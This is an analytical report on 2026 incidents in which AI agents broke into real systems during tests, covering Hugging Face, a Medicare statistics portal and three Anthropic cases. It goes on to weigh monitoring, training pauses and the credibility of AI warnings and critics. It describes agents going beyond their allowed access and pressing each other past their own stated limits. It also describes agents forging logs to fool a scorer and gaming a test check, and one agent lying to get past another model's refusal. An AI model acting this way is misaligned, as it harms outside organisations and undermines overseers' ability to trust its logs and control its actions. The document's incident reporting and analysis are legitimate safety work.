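The agents discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared service that supplied them with software. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three researchers to OpenAI to study what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

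Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But the published description of ExploitGym mentions a second check, on whether an agent got its flag by exploiting the intended flaw. The agents spent days looking for ways to get past this check, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how it worked. The break-in gained them nothing, because OpenAI hadn't included the check in its own version of the test.

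Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code. They later also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The models write working notes before they act, and in many of these notes they described the attack as outside the task. One agent wrote that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

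Refusals were rare among agents that had been reading the messages for a while. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% quickly joined in. One agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did, which testing agents one at a time would have missed. Risk estimates based on test results can also miss this kind of influence, because they usually treat each run as a separate chance of failure.

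### The Medicare portal

The Australian case did less damage but is in some ways more worrying. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), someone had asked an internal OpenAI agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government health institute. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

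The portal holds statistics for researchers, not medical records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said that the agent had accessed "aggregate health statistics and internal file names" and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, was more troubled by the agent's behaviour, saying it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" when the portal refused its requests.

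The Hugging Face attack arose from a hacking test, which could explain the hacking. That doesn't explain the Medicare case or an earlier episode at OpenAI, in which agents with ordinary office tasks tried to get around an obstacle. Nobody had asked the Medicare agent to hack anything. In the OpenAI episode, which happened during training in May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to break into the same internal software service to get online.

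### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed.

All six runs were hacking exercises. The model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the tests, had misunderstood each other. The three models involved behaved differently when they came across evidence that their targets were real.

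Claude Opus 4.7's task was to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, and it reached a database with several hundred rows. In all four runs it eventually recognised in its notes that the system was real, but continued.

Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's passwords to get further into its systems. Early in its notes, the model had written that publishing the program on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later concluded in the notes that the internet must be fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

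The third model, which Anthropic used only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it had written in its notes that the company was real.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That fairly describes how the models got online, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had identified its target as real. Anthropic itself also says that Mythos 5's behaviour fell "short of ideal". The company sees some sign that newer models behave better, but warns against concluding much from three cases that differed in many other ways.

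Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems in tests before release, according to Axios.

### How long it took to notice

The table leaves out Meta, whose disclosure Axios mentions only in passing.

| Date in 2026 | System | In public use or under test | Safeguards | Who discovered it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Internal OpenAI agent | Internal research | Without those of public models | OpenAI, by 12 August | Non-public data from Medicare's statistics portal |
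| 11–13 July | OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Under test | Reduced | Hugging Face; OpenAI found its own role on 20 July | Code run on 41 servers, stolen passwords and code |
| April–July | Claude Opus 4.7 | Under test | No misuse filters or monitoring | Anthropic, 24 July | Passwords and access to one company's database |
| April–July | Claude Mythos 5 | Under test | No misuse filters or monitoring | Anthropic, 24 July | Malicious program on 15 systems, a security firm's passwords |
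| April–July | Anthropic research model | Under test | No misuse filters or monitoring | Anthropic, 24 July | One company's application |

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and getting online when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a hacking test whose agents were communicating through the board, and the people on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July OpenAI found that something had taken over the shared software service. It made repairs and resumed the tests two days later, but the people in charge of the response had not realized that the agents were working together.

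Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had obtained OpenAI's data. OpenAI took three more days to find evidence that the attack had come from its own test.

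The Medicare breach took much longer to surface. OpenAI searched through what it called billions of runs and had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. It told the Australian government 29 days later, by emailing a public inbox for security tips. Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, took almost 36 hours to read the email, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

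Anthropic found all three of its incidents within a day of starting to look. But the earliest dated from April, and the two organisations it managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic went through its records because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that followed the same attack. If Hugging Face hadn't spotted the intrusion, the public might not know about any of these cases.

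That is the best argument people issuing these warnings can make from the break-ins, but some of them have overstated it. According to El Cronista, speakers at a conference during the UN General Assembly in September said that independent researchers, not the technology companies, had discovered the breaches. That is wrong about the Medicare breach, which OpenAI found and reported itself, though late.

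Two speakers at the same event, Nick Moës of The Future Society and Adam Gleave of FAR AI, said that the world had avoided a catastrophe either by chance or because the models were pursuing very specific goals. The second explanation fits the evidence well, since the agents at Hugging Face were trying to get a passing score and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. This supports Christiano's claim that training produces models that chase scores, but it is not evidence that such models would try to take over. Anthropic found no sign in its runs of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

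The agents' attempts to alter their records are harder to dismiss. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed an interest in changing the logs of their own actions, and about 7% of the logs contained false entries. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, and the false entries METR found were small trials. But people rely on the same logs to work out what an agent did, and METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better forgeries.

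### Do the tests measure the risk of products?

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the safeguards on their products would have stopped these attacks. OpenAI tested part of this claim by repeating the hacking tasks with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, and found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also reported that its current system for monitoring models' notes would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

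The first result is a good reason not to treat the break-ins as a forecast of what ChatGPT will do. The second is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had improved the monitor during its investigation, when it already knew what to look for. A monitor adjusted after an incident will probably detect that incident. OpenAI also ran both tests on its own systems.

Even a hundredfold reduction in the rate of attacks leaves a risk if people use a product often enough. Suppose an unprotected agent attacks outside systems in one of every 1,000 difficult tasks, and a protected one in one of every 100,000. If customers set ten million such tasks a year, the protected agent would still attack about 100 times a year. Most customers never set a task as hard as the ones in ExploitGym, so the real number might be far lower, but nobody outside the companies has the figures to calculate it.

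Published rates from tests differ by a factor of almost 2,000, but they measure different things. Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into a real organisation's systems, and found six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, counted unsanctioned actions and recorded them in 10 of 122 runs with safeguards off, or 8%.

The institute's rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 122 runs. The true rate in its set-up could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The 10 runs contained 19 unsanctioned actions. If those actions had been scattered at random over all 122 runs, about 18 runs would have had at least one. The actions therefore seem to have clustered, much as failures do in METR's other tests, and an agent that took one unsanctioned action was more likely to take another.

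The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the first two disclosures "do not establish an industry pattern" but do show that the risk is "no longer hypothetical". Both points still seem right, although Meta's admission and the Medicare breach have since added to the known cases.

Saying that these were only tests is a weak defence, because Hugging Face's servers and the Medicare portal were real. Testing an agent can affect people who have never heard of it. Raji and the 25 scientists in *Science* want developers to test their systems thoroughly before release. But developers can hardly learn how well a model hacks without letting it try, so stricter testing could make accidents like these more common unless the sandboxes also improve. Anthropic now says that test environments need the same security as any other system its models run in.

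What the agents did matters more than their intentions, though people on both sides argue about the intentions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, saw no malice on OpenAI's part. A lack of malice is a good reason not to treat OpenAI as a criminal, but Hugging Face had to clean up its servers either way.

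### What users report

Some evidence does come from products on sale. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected posts on X in which users described AI agents deceiving or disobeying them. According to Common Dreams, it found nearly 700 incidents of what it calls "scheming" between October 2025 and March 2026, and they became almost five times as frequent over that period. The UK government's AI institute backed the research.

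In one case, Google's Gemini refused to transcribe a YouTube video, and Anthropic's coding agent got it to comply by claiming that the user had a hearing impairment. In another, xAI's chatbot Grok told a user for months that people were reviewing his suggested edits to the company's online encyclopedia. Grok invented ticket numbers and waiting times for a review process that didn't exist.

These posts show that products with their normal safeguards sometimes behave this way, which tests without safeguards can't establish. The screenshots also capture the behaviour in real use, where nobody designed the situation to provoke it.

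The posts can't show how common the behaviour is, because nobody knows how many conversations went well. People post what is funny or outrageous, and few would share a screenshot of an agent that correctly admitted it had failed. The fivefold rise is just as hard to interpret because, as with the growing list of court cases, more people may be using agents, or users may have become more likely to post about strange results.

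Deception is also difficult to tell from an ordinary mistake. Grok's invented tickets may have been hallucinations. Its later admission that it had misled the user is weak evidence of deception, since a language model accused of lying may well produce a confession because that is a likely reply. The case of the transcribed video is stronger evidence, because the false claim got the agent past a refusal.

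The researchers described most of the incidents as low-stakes, but they fear that the same behaviour could become catastrophic once AI systems do more important work. They want governments to track such incidents as they track disease outbreaks. Epidemiologists start with reports of unusual cases, then test samples of the population to find out how far a disease has spread. An AI company could do something similar by having outsiders check a random sample of its agents' work, with users' private details removed.

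### Pauses and investigations

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. According to an AI-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the company also temporarily halted some training.

On 25 July, OpenAI shut down the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, which it called a "warning shot". In August it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and late that month its largest planned training run was still on hold. In September it paused training of its latest models again after agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

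These expensive pauses are evidence that companies will stop work on their most valuable models when something goes wrong. They also show that the first round of repairs wasn't enough, or at least that OpenAI didn't think it was. Each time, the company itself decided to pause and later to resume.

OpenAI's new rules for emergencies may matter more than the pauses. Staff now have 30 minutes after the most severe alerts to establish that the alarm was false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the agents. Under a rule like this, the people on call on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue. OpenAI also requires monitoring of a model's notes whenever it gives a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol access to tools during training or testing.

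Outsiders have had only a limited ability to check whether such measures address the causes. OpenAI chose which dates METR and Redwood could investigate and could remove confidential information from their report. The agreed questions did not cover its planned repairs or the effectiveness of its safeguards. The researchers had six days at the company and relied heavily on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to read the logs. METR took no payment and stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some decisions about the text.

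In late July, shortly before it agreed to these terms, METR called for independent investigations that would trace such behaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's remedies would work, The Decoder reports. A full investigation could take weeks or months. For now, outsiders can mostly investigate only when a developer invites them, although US state officials have begun to use their legal powers. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents.

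In Australia, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach on 23 November, at a senator's request. In them, officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the officials were ready. The incident has also strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. A deadline in that law for reporting break-ins could prevent another delay like the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery of the breach and its email. The law would not address slow detection, such as the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach, unless it also required companies to monitor what their agents do.

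## How far to trust the people who warn

Much of what the public knows about the break-ins came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell AI, or from researchers to whom OpenAI gave access. Outside critics also have things to sell, including books and rival methods. A speaker's interest is a reason to check a claim, but it can't show that the claim is false. Readers can also judge speakers by how their earlier warnings turned out, though many famous warnings were too vague to score.

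### Warnings that advertise

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype", the word Raji and colleagues use for criticism that takes sellers' claims at face value. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects it with a joke by the writer Cory Doctorow about the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps offering investors. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds is helping Zuckerberg make that pitch. In a later essay, summarised in Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained that academics who denounce technology's harms often study hyped inventions that hardly anyone uses yet.

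The charge is more serious when the person giving the warning also sells the product. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that governments move too slowly for AI. As evidence, he wrote that in four years models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That claim may persuade a senator to act faster, but it may also persuade a customer to subscribe. Quartz wrote that an earlier essay of his "also reads as a positioning statement". More bluntly, Scripting News' *Friday, November 27, 2026* (2026) called developers' worry that bots will design better bots "also marketing" and asked them to make the existing bots less forgetful.

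Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" about ten weeks before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, on 19 November. The timing looks suspicious. Criti-hype explains why a chief executive would call his technology powerful, but it explains less well why he would ask for a slower industry just before selling shares in a company that investors expect to grow. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the charge that Amodei frightens people to protect his market position and sees a sincere sense of obligation instead.

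Sincerity is hard to judge from prose, so it helps to ask who would pay for the remedy. A law that costs every developer the same amount hurts small developers most, and LeCun suspects that large companies want roughly this. A restriction that a company imposes only on itself gives it no such advantage. According to *AI #197*, an issue of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, Amodei's sequel to the essay contained both kinds of remedy: five things that AI legislation should include, and steps that Anthropic had already taken alone.

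Employees deny that the fear is marketing. Coxon, who insisted that his former colleagues' fear was sincere, has pledged to donate his equity, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Many people signed the employees' letter anonymously, which would be unusual if the letter were marketing.

Some invented numbers show why a costly warning is better evidence of belief than a cheap one. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that a speaker believes a warning or doesn't. Suppose also that 90% of executives who believed it would say so in public, and so would 60% of those who didn't, because it is good publicity. Hearing an executive say it then raises the chance that he believes it to

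$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.6} = 60\%$$

Suppose that 5% of employees who believed the warning would resign over it and give up their shares, but only 0.5% of those who didn't. A resignation would then raise the chance that an employee believes the warning from 50% to $0.05/0.055 \approx 91\%$, but it is still only evidence about what the employee believes.

Pauses are costly too. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) cites a report that the Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop, and a finished model earns nothing while its developer holds it back. But OpenAI's sacrifice was smaller than it first looked. It shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra but had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November. It also had ordinary reasons to be careful, since its agents had broken into another company and state officials were asking for documents. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI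 takes uncontrolled agents seriously, but much weaker evidence that its executives expect a catastrophe.

### What the critics sell

Marcus is a bestselling author who has founded two AI companies, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?* His book *Taming Silicon Valley* argues that AI is on the wrong path technically and morally. He also has a preferred alternative. In one newsletter post, which was followed by an appeal for paid subscriptions, he wrote that different approaches, perhaps neurosymbolic ones, might prove "vastly more valuable" than generative AI.

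He probably didn't form his opinion because of these interests, since he already held it in the 1990s, when it brought him little except hostile reviews. They could still affect how he reads new evidence. Someone known for predicting that a technology will disappoint benefits from each disappointment, just as Amodei benefits from each sign that it is powerful.

Other critics are in a similar position. Obsolete's *Will AI Break the Internet?* (2026) introduces a *Guardian* article that blames the AI industry for making computer systems less safe and calls for a freeze on the most advanced development. It ends by recommending the writer's new book. A doctor's warning about smoking would still be credible if she had written a book about it, because readers could check her public evidence without trusting her. Insiders at AI companies often ask people to trust evidence they can't see, so their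 interests matter more.

### Keeping score

People can score a warning fairly only if it gives a date by which the event should have happened, it sets a threshold that separates the event from something milder, and someone other than the speaker can judge the result. "AI will hurt patients" meets none of these conditions, but a more specific warning could meet all three, such as "By the end of 2027, a hospital's own inquiry will blame an AI agent for a death."

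Without such rules, the verdict on a warning depends on when someone judges it. After Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, Altman wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic", according to Fortune (2025). In August 2025, after a disappointing launch of GPT-5, Lichtenberg (2025) wrote in *‘It’s almost tragic’* that the backlash against AI was validating Marcus, but a year later the 2022 essay looked much worse.

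The table applies the rules to some well-known claims. These claims are well known partly because they turned out spectacularly right or wrong, so they can't show how accurate experts usually are.

| Who and when | Original words | Date | Threshold | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Unclear | Wrong about the job, partly right about reading images |
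| Bender and colleagues, 2021 | Bad actors could produce "large quantities of seemingly coherent texts" | None | Low | Happened |
| Bender and colleagues, 2021 | Models combine words "without any reference to meaning" | None | No agreed test | Can't be scored |
| LeCun, January 2022 | "it's never going to learn about this" | Never | A simple question | Wrong within about a year |
| Christiano, February 2022 | "Maybe I'd go 8% on 'gets gold'" | 2025 | Gold-medal score | Happened in July 2025 |
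| Marcus, March 2022 | "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns" | Already | None | Wrong about AI as a whole, arguable about model size |
| Marcus, August 2023 | "What if Generative AI turned out to be a Dud?" | None | None | Undecided |

Hinton made his prediction at a conference in Toronto, where he also said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it might take ten years instead of five. Ten years have passed, and hospitals still train and hire radiologists. In 2025 he told *The New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant the analysis of images. Software does that well, but a radiologist also talks to patients and other doctors, decides which scans to do and takes responsibility for the result. Following his advice would have made the shortage of radiologists worse. His mistake was about speed, and it bears on his warnings about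 extinction mainly because they also depend on how fast AI improves.

LeCun and Christiano made the opposite mistake. LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. In 2023, GPT-4 could answer questions like the one LeCun had chosen, though that doesn't prove it had the world model he cares about.

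Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of achieving a gold-medal score by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI, had said at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that score in July 2025. This doesn't refute Christiano, since events with an 8% chance do happen. It roughly doubles the odds that Yudkowsky had the better model of AI progress ($0.16/0.08$), which is a modest update. Forecasters who give probabilities can be scored over many questions, whereas a single counterexample refutes a forecast of "never".

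Read narrowly, Marcus's 2022 claim was that training ever larger models on ever more data was bringing smaller gains. Fortune lists signs from late 2024 that this was happening, including remarks by the investor Marc Andreessen. The growth in METR's time horizons contradicts the broader reading, which the title invites, that AI was about to stall. According to Zvi in *AI #196*, a mathematician and Claude produced a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, settling a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

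Marcus also argues in his defence that since late 2023 companies have surrounded their models with conventional programming, creating the hybrid he had recommended. He said this in an interview published on 7 November and described in Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), adding, in effect, that everyone does it now but nobody wants to admit it. The article cites a university study that put 98.4% of the code of Anthropic's programming agent outside the basic loop that connects the model to its tools.

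Marcus has a point about the products, since a language model can't open a file without software around it. But lines of code are a poor measure of which part does the reasoning, just as most of a car's parts are outside the engine. And if any language model with ordinary software around it counts as neurosymbolic, almost no success of language models could count as evidence against his claim. We could score the claim now only if someone had settled the definition in 2022.

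Marcus's warning about a financial dud is even harder to judge. He predicted price wars, thin profits and no lasting lead for OpenAI, and argues that all three have come true. He admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. On 13 November he wrote that Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in six months and CoreWeave's 54%, and that Anthropic, which had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion, would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. "Those numbers sure look like a bubble popping to me," he concluded.

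Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is evidence against calling it a dud, although investors can be wrong, and Marcus says the company has had only one profitable quarter. Huang's resignation from Nvidia also caused part of the market's fall. Zvi reports that the market dropped so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate him. Trouble at one supplier is weak evidence about whether the technology is useful or will ever pay for itself. The dispute can't be settled until Marcus names a level of profit and a year.

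The most modest claims in the *Stochastic Parrots* paper have held up best. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its models, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience. This confirms that bad actors would use the technology, but not that they would persuade many people. As the table shows, warnings with dates and thresholds tend to be proved wrong more often than vague ones, so a reader who only counts mistakes will trust the vaguest speakers most.

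### The Microsoft outage

In the same post of 13 November, Marcus wrote that "nobody will be surprised if" that week's Microsoft outage "stems from code that was written by generative AI". Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, had gone down for almost 24 hours. British hospitals cancelled some operations, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Marcus made no factual claim about the cause, so his sentence would be hard to refute even if AI had nothing to do with the outage. But it appeared in a list of generative AI's failures, and a reader could easily take the outage as another of them.

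Microsoft has since traced the outage to a July update of the servers that direct traffic to its services, according to the company's preliminary report, summarised in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). The update contained a defect that made processes queue for the same internal resource, which used up a server's processor and memory under heavy load. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had mostly tested on weaker ones.

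The defect caused no trouble for over three months. Then Microsoft's systems moved traffic from Teams, its chat service, onto the same servers while nearly 14% of their capacity was unavailable. When one server stopped responding, its traffic went to the next, which hit the same defect. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

Reports differ on what Microsoft denied about AI's role in the outage. International Business Times quotes the company as calling it "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI". Business Today's *Microsoft sets 1 hour recovery goal after historic outage* reports a narrower denial, that AI agents didn't cause it. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) says that Microsoft ruled out the use of AI tools. That most directly addresses Marcus's suggestion, but it is a newspaper's paraphrase,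 and Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so it has an interest in ruling them out. The available evidence is against his suggestion, though an outsider can't check who or what wrote the July update.

Even if Microsoft admitted that AI wrote the code behind the outage, that would be weak evidence that AI was to blame. Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* reports that Satya Nadella, the company's chief executive, said in April 2025 that AI wrote as much as 30% of its code. If AI's code were as good as people's, it would still contain about 30% of the defects. Testing on the wrong machines would also have missed a person's mistake. To blame AI, one would have to show that its code fails more often, or that engineers understand it less well when they have to repair it.

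Two other critics of AI were more careful. Hanna and Muldowney, in *Why is Everything Breaking?*, concede that AI-written code might be responsible for some of November's outages, but they doubt that companies would ever reveal it. They think the more likely cause is technical debt, the shortcuts and missing documentation that build up when companies value speed over maintenance. They do say the push for AI has made this worse by encouraging companies to lay off people who understood the old systems. Their restraint is more persuasive because they too would have gained from simply blaming AI-written code, since their newsletter ends with an advertisement for their book, *The AI Con*.

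Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* describes another indirect way AI could cause outages. AI now finds software flaws so quickly that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 of them in one monthly update, compared with about 170 a year earlier, and every fix can break something. This may well explain other outages, but it fits Microsoft's less well because the July update had been in use for months.

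Marcus had a better case earlier in 2026, when Amazon itself named AI as a possible cause of failures of its shopping site, against its own commercial interest. Its managers told engineers that "gen-AI assisted changes" may have been a "contributing factor", according to Futurism's *A Grim Truth Is Emerging in Employers' AI Experiments*. Amazon then required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. In *A spate of outages*, Marcus took the episode as confirmation of his warning that AI-written code would be hard to maintain. He also acknowledged that some of the latest systems did better than earlier ones.

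### How typical are the famous speakers?

Hinton, LeCun and Marcus get invited to speak because they hold strong views. Surveys show what less famous researchers think. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports one of the largest, which the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. The group contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 answered, a response rate of 15%.

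About 68% of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Hinton's estimate of 10–20% is therefore above the typical answer but far from unusual. The researchers also worried about nearer dangers, and 86% thought AI's potential to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

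The 15% response rate leaves a lot of room for error. If 40% of those who answered gave extinction at least a 10% chance, they make up 6% of everyone contacted. If everyone who didn't answer agreed with them, the share would be 91%. Neither extreme is believable, but researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer a survey about its future, or perhaps less likely because they were tired of being asked.

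The answers also depended on wording, so publishing papers about AI evidently doesn't make someone good at forecasting it. The median chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5% when the question mentioned AI advances in general. It was 10% when the question mentioned people's inability to control AI, even though that is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. The typical respondent gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the answer was 2116.

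AI Impacts published a newer survey in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024. Neither survey measures what researchers think now, after the break-ins and two years in which models improved faster than many of them expected.

Researchers may also disagree because they haven't heard the same arguments. The 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* questioned 111 AI experts, too few to represent the field. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would find the same means useful, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off. The people least familiar with such ideas tended to be the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may seek them out,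 and a single survey can't show which.

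## How industry conferences receive the warnings

Marcus and Hinton often give their warnings at conferences that AI companies help fund. People go to these events to find customers, investors or products, so a warning that the products don't work could be bad for business. Organisers still give the critics prominent slots, and some present them as one side of a debate. Executives on the same programme often partly agree with the critics, and some companies use the critics' warnings to sell an alternative. The best-documented mockery of the critics comes from outside the conferences.

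### Who pays for the stage

Web Summit Vancouver is a large technology fair run by an events company. Techcouver (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM and Dell exhibited there in May 2026. KPMG (2026) sponsored a start-up contest that its own staff helped to judge. IBM (2026) promised to show how its AI was "helping organizations turn breakthrough innovation into real-world impact".

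Axios, a news company, runs a series of AI+ Summits. It named five sponsors for its San Francisco summit in December 2025: AstraZeneca, Atlassian, Bank of America, Meta and Securus Technologies (Axios, 2025). The programme listed the speakers from Atlassian and Bank of America under a separate heading, "View from the Top". This separated sponsors from guests, but readers couldn't tell from the heading alone that the speakers' employers were sponsors.

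Ai4, a conference in Las Vegas, is even more commercial. Ai4 (2026) gave two figures for its exhibitors and sponsors in the same press release, more than 400 and more than 470. They included Nvidia, AMD and Google Cloud, and some sessions took place on a "Google Stage", according to an earlier Ai4 announcement.

Bug Bash, a small conference on software correctness, had about 200 attendees at its first edition, according to *Jesse's Notes from the Antithesis BugBash Conference*. Its organiser, Antithesis, sells a bug-finding tool and invited people to try it in a demo room (Antithesis, 2026).

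An Irish government department organised the International AI Summit in Dublin, according to the Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *International AI Summit* (2026), so it wasn't strictly an industry event. But the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2026) provided an exhibition for companies' AI products, and Infobae's *Google DeepMind pide estándares internacionales para el desarrollo y uso seguro* (2026) reports that executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the roughly 1,500 people there.

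Marcus and Hinton mostly appeared in interviews and panels, which gave a moderator or another guest the chance to push back.

| Event | Who gave the warning, and how | Others on the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Web Summit Vancouver, May 2025 | Marcus, in an opening-night interview with Amy Nordrum of *MIT Technology Review* | Jay Graber, head of the social network Bluesky |
| Axios AI+ Summit, December 2025 | Marcus, in an interview with Axios' Ina Fried | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; Aaron Levie of Box; Bret Taylor of OpenAI and Sierra |
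| Bug Bash, Washington, April 2026 | Marcus, in a 45-minute slot with Antithesis' chief executive, Will Wilson | Engineers from OpenAI, Google and smaller software companies |
| Web Summit Vancouver, May 2026 | Marcus, in a keynote interview with the writer Zachary Karabell | Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon; Joelle Pineau of the AI company Cohere |
| Ai4, Las Vegas, August 2026 | Hinton, on a panel moderated by Yun-Hee Kim of *The Washington Post* | Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Andrew Ng of Coursera |
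| International AI Summit, Dublin, October 2026 | Hassabis, speaking on stage | Brad Smith of Microsoft; Eileen O'Mara of Stripe |

### The critic as balance

Web Summit's *Meet our first 50 speakers* (2025) billed Marcus as a professor, scientist, author, entrepreneur and "AI contrarian". It listed the company chiefs around him by job title only. Trends MENA's *Generative AI’s most prominent skeptic doubles down* (2025) dates his interview with Nordrum to 27 May.

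BetaKit's *Web Summit Vancouver's opening night offers thoughtful critiques and alternatives* (2025) welcomed the change from Web Summit's previous Canadian conference, Collision, which it said could be prone to "soft questions". Marcus spoke to an "at-capacity crowd", according to Future Nexus' *Web Summit Dispatch* (2025). The Star reported that away from the main stage, most conversations among the 15,000 attendees were about AI's "seemingly infinite promise".

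The conference featured both a promotional talk and a warning about AI at work, on separate stages. Maria Palma, founder of the investment firm Freestyle Capital, told a packed room that change was happening "in minutes" and that she "cannot think of a job or industry that isn't impacted by AI". Marcus said that companies had sold generative AI "like snake oil", as a cure for everything. He cited a study of 7,000 workplaces that found "no significant impact on earnings or recorded hours in any occupation".

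Both can be right, because an accountant may use a chatbot every day and still work the same hours for the same pay. But Palma's claim is hard to test, since almost anything could count as an impact, even a window cleaner asking a chatbot to write an invoice. Future Nexus quotes no figures from her. A sceptical listener could have asked how long the companies she invests in took to release a product before and after adopting AI.

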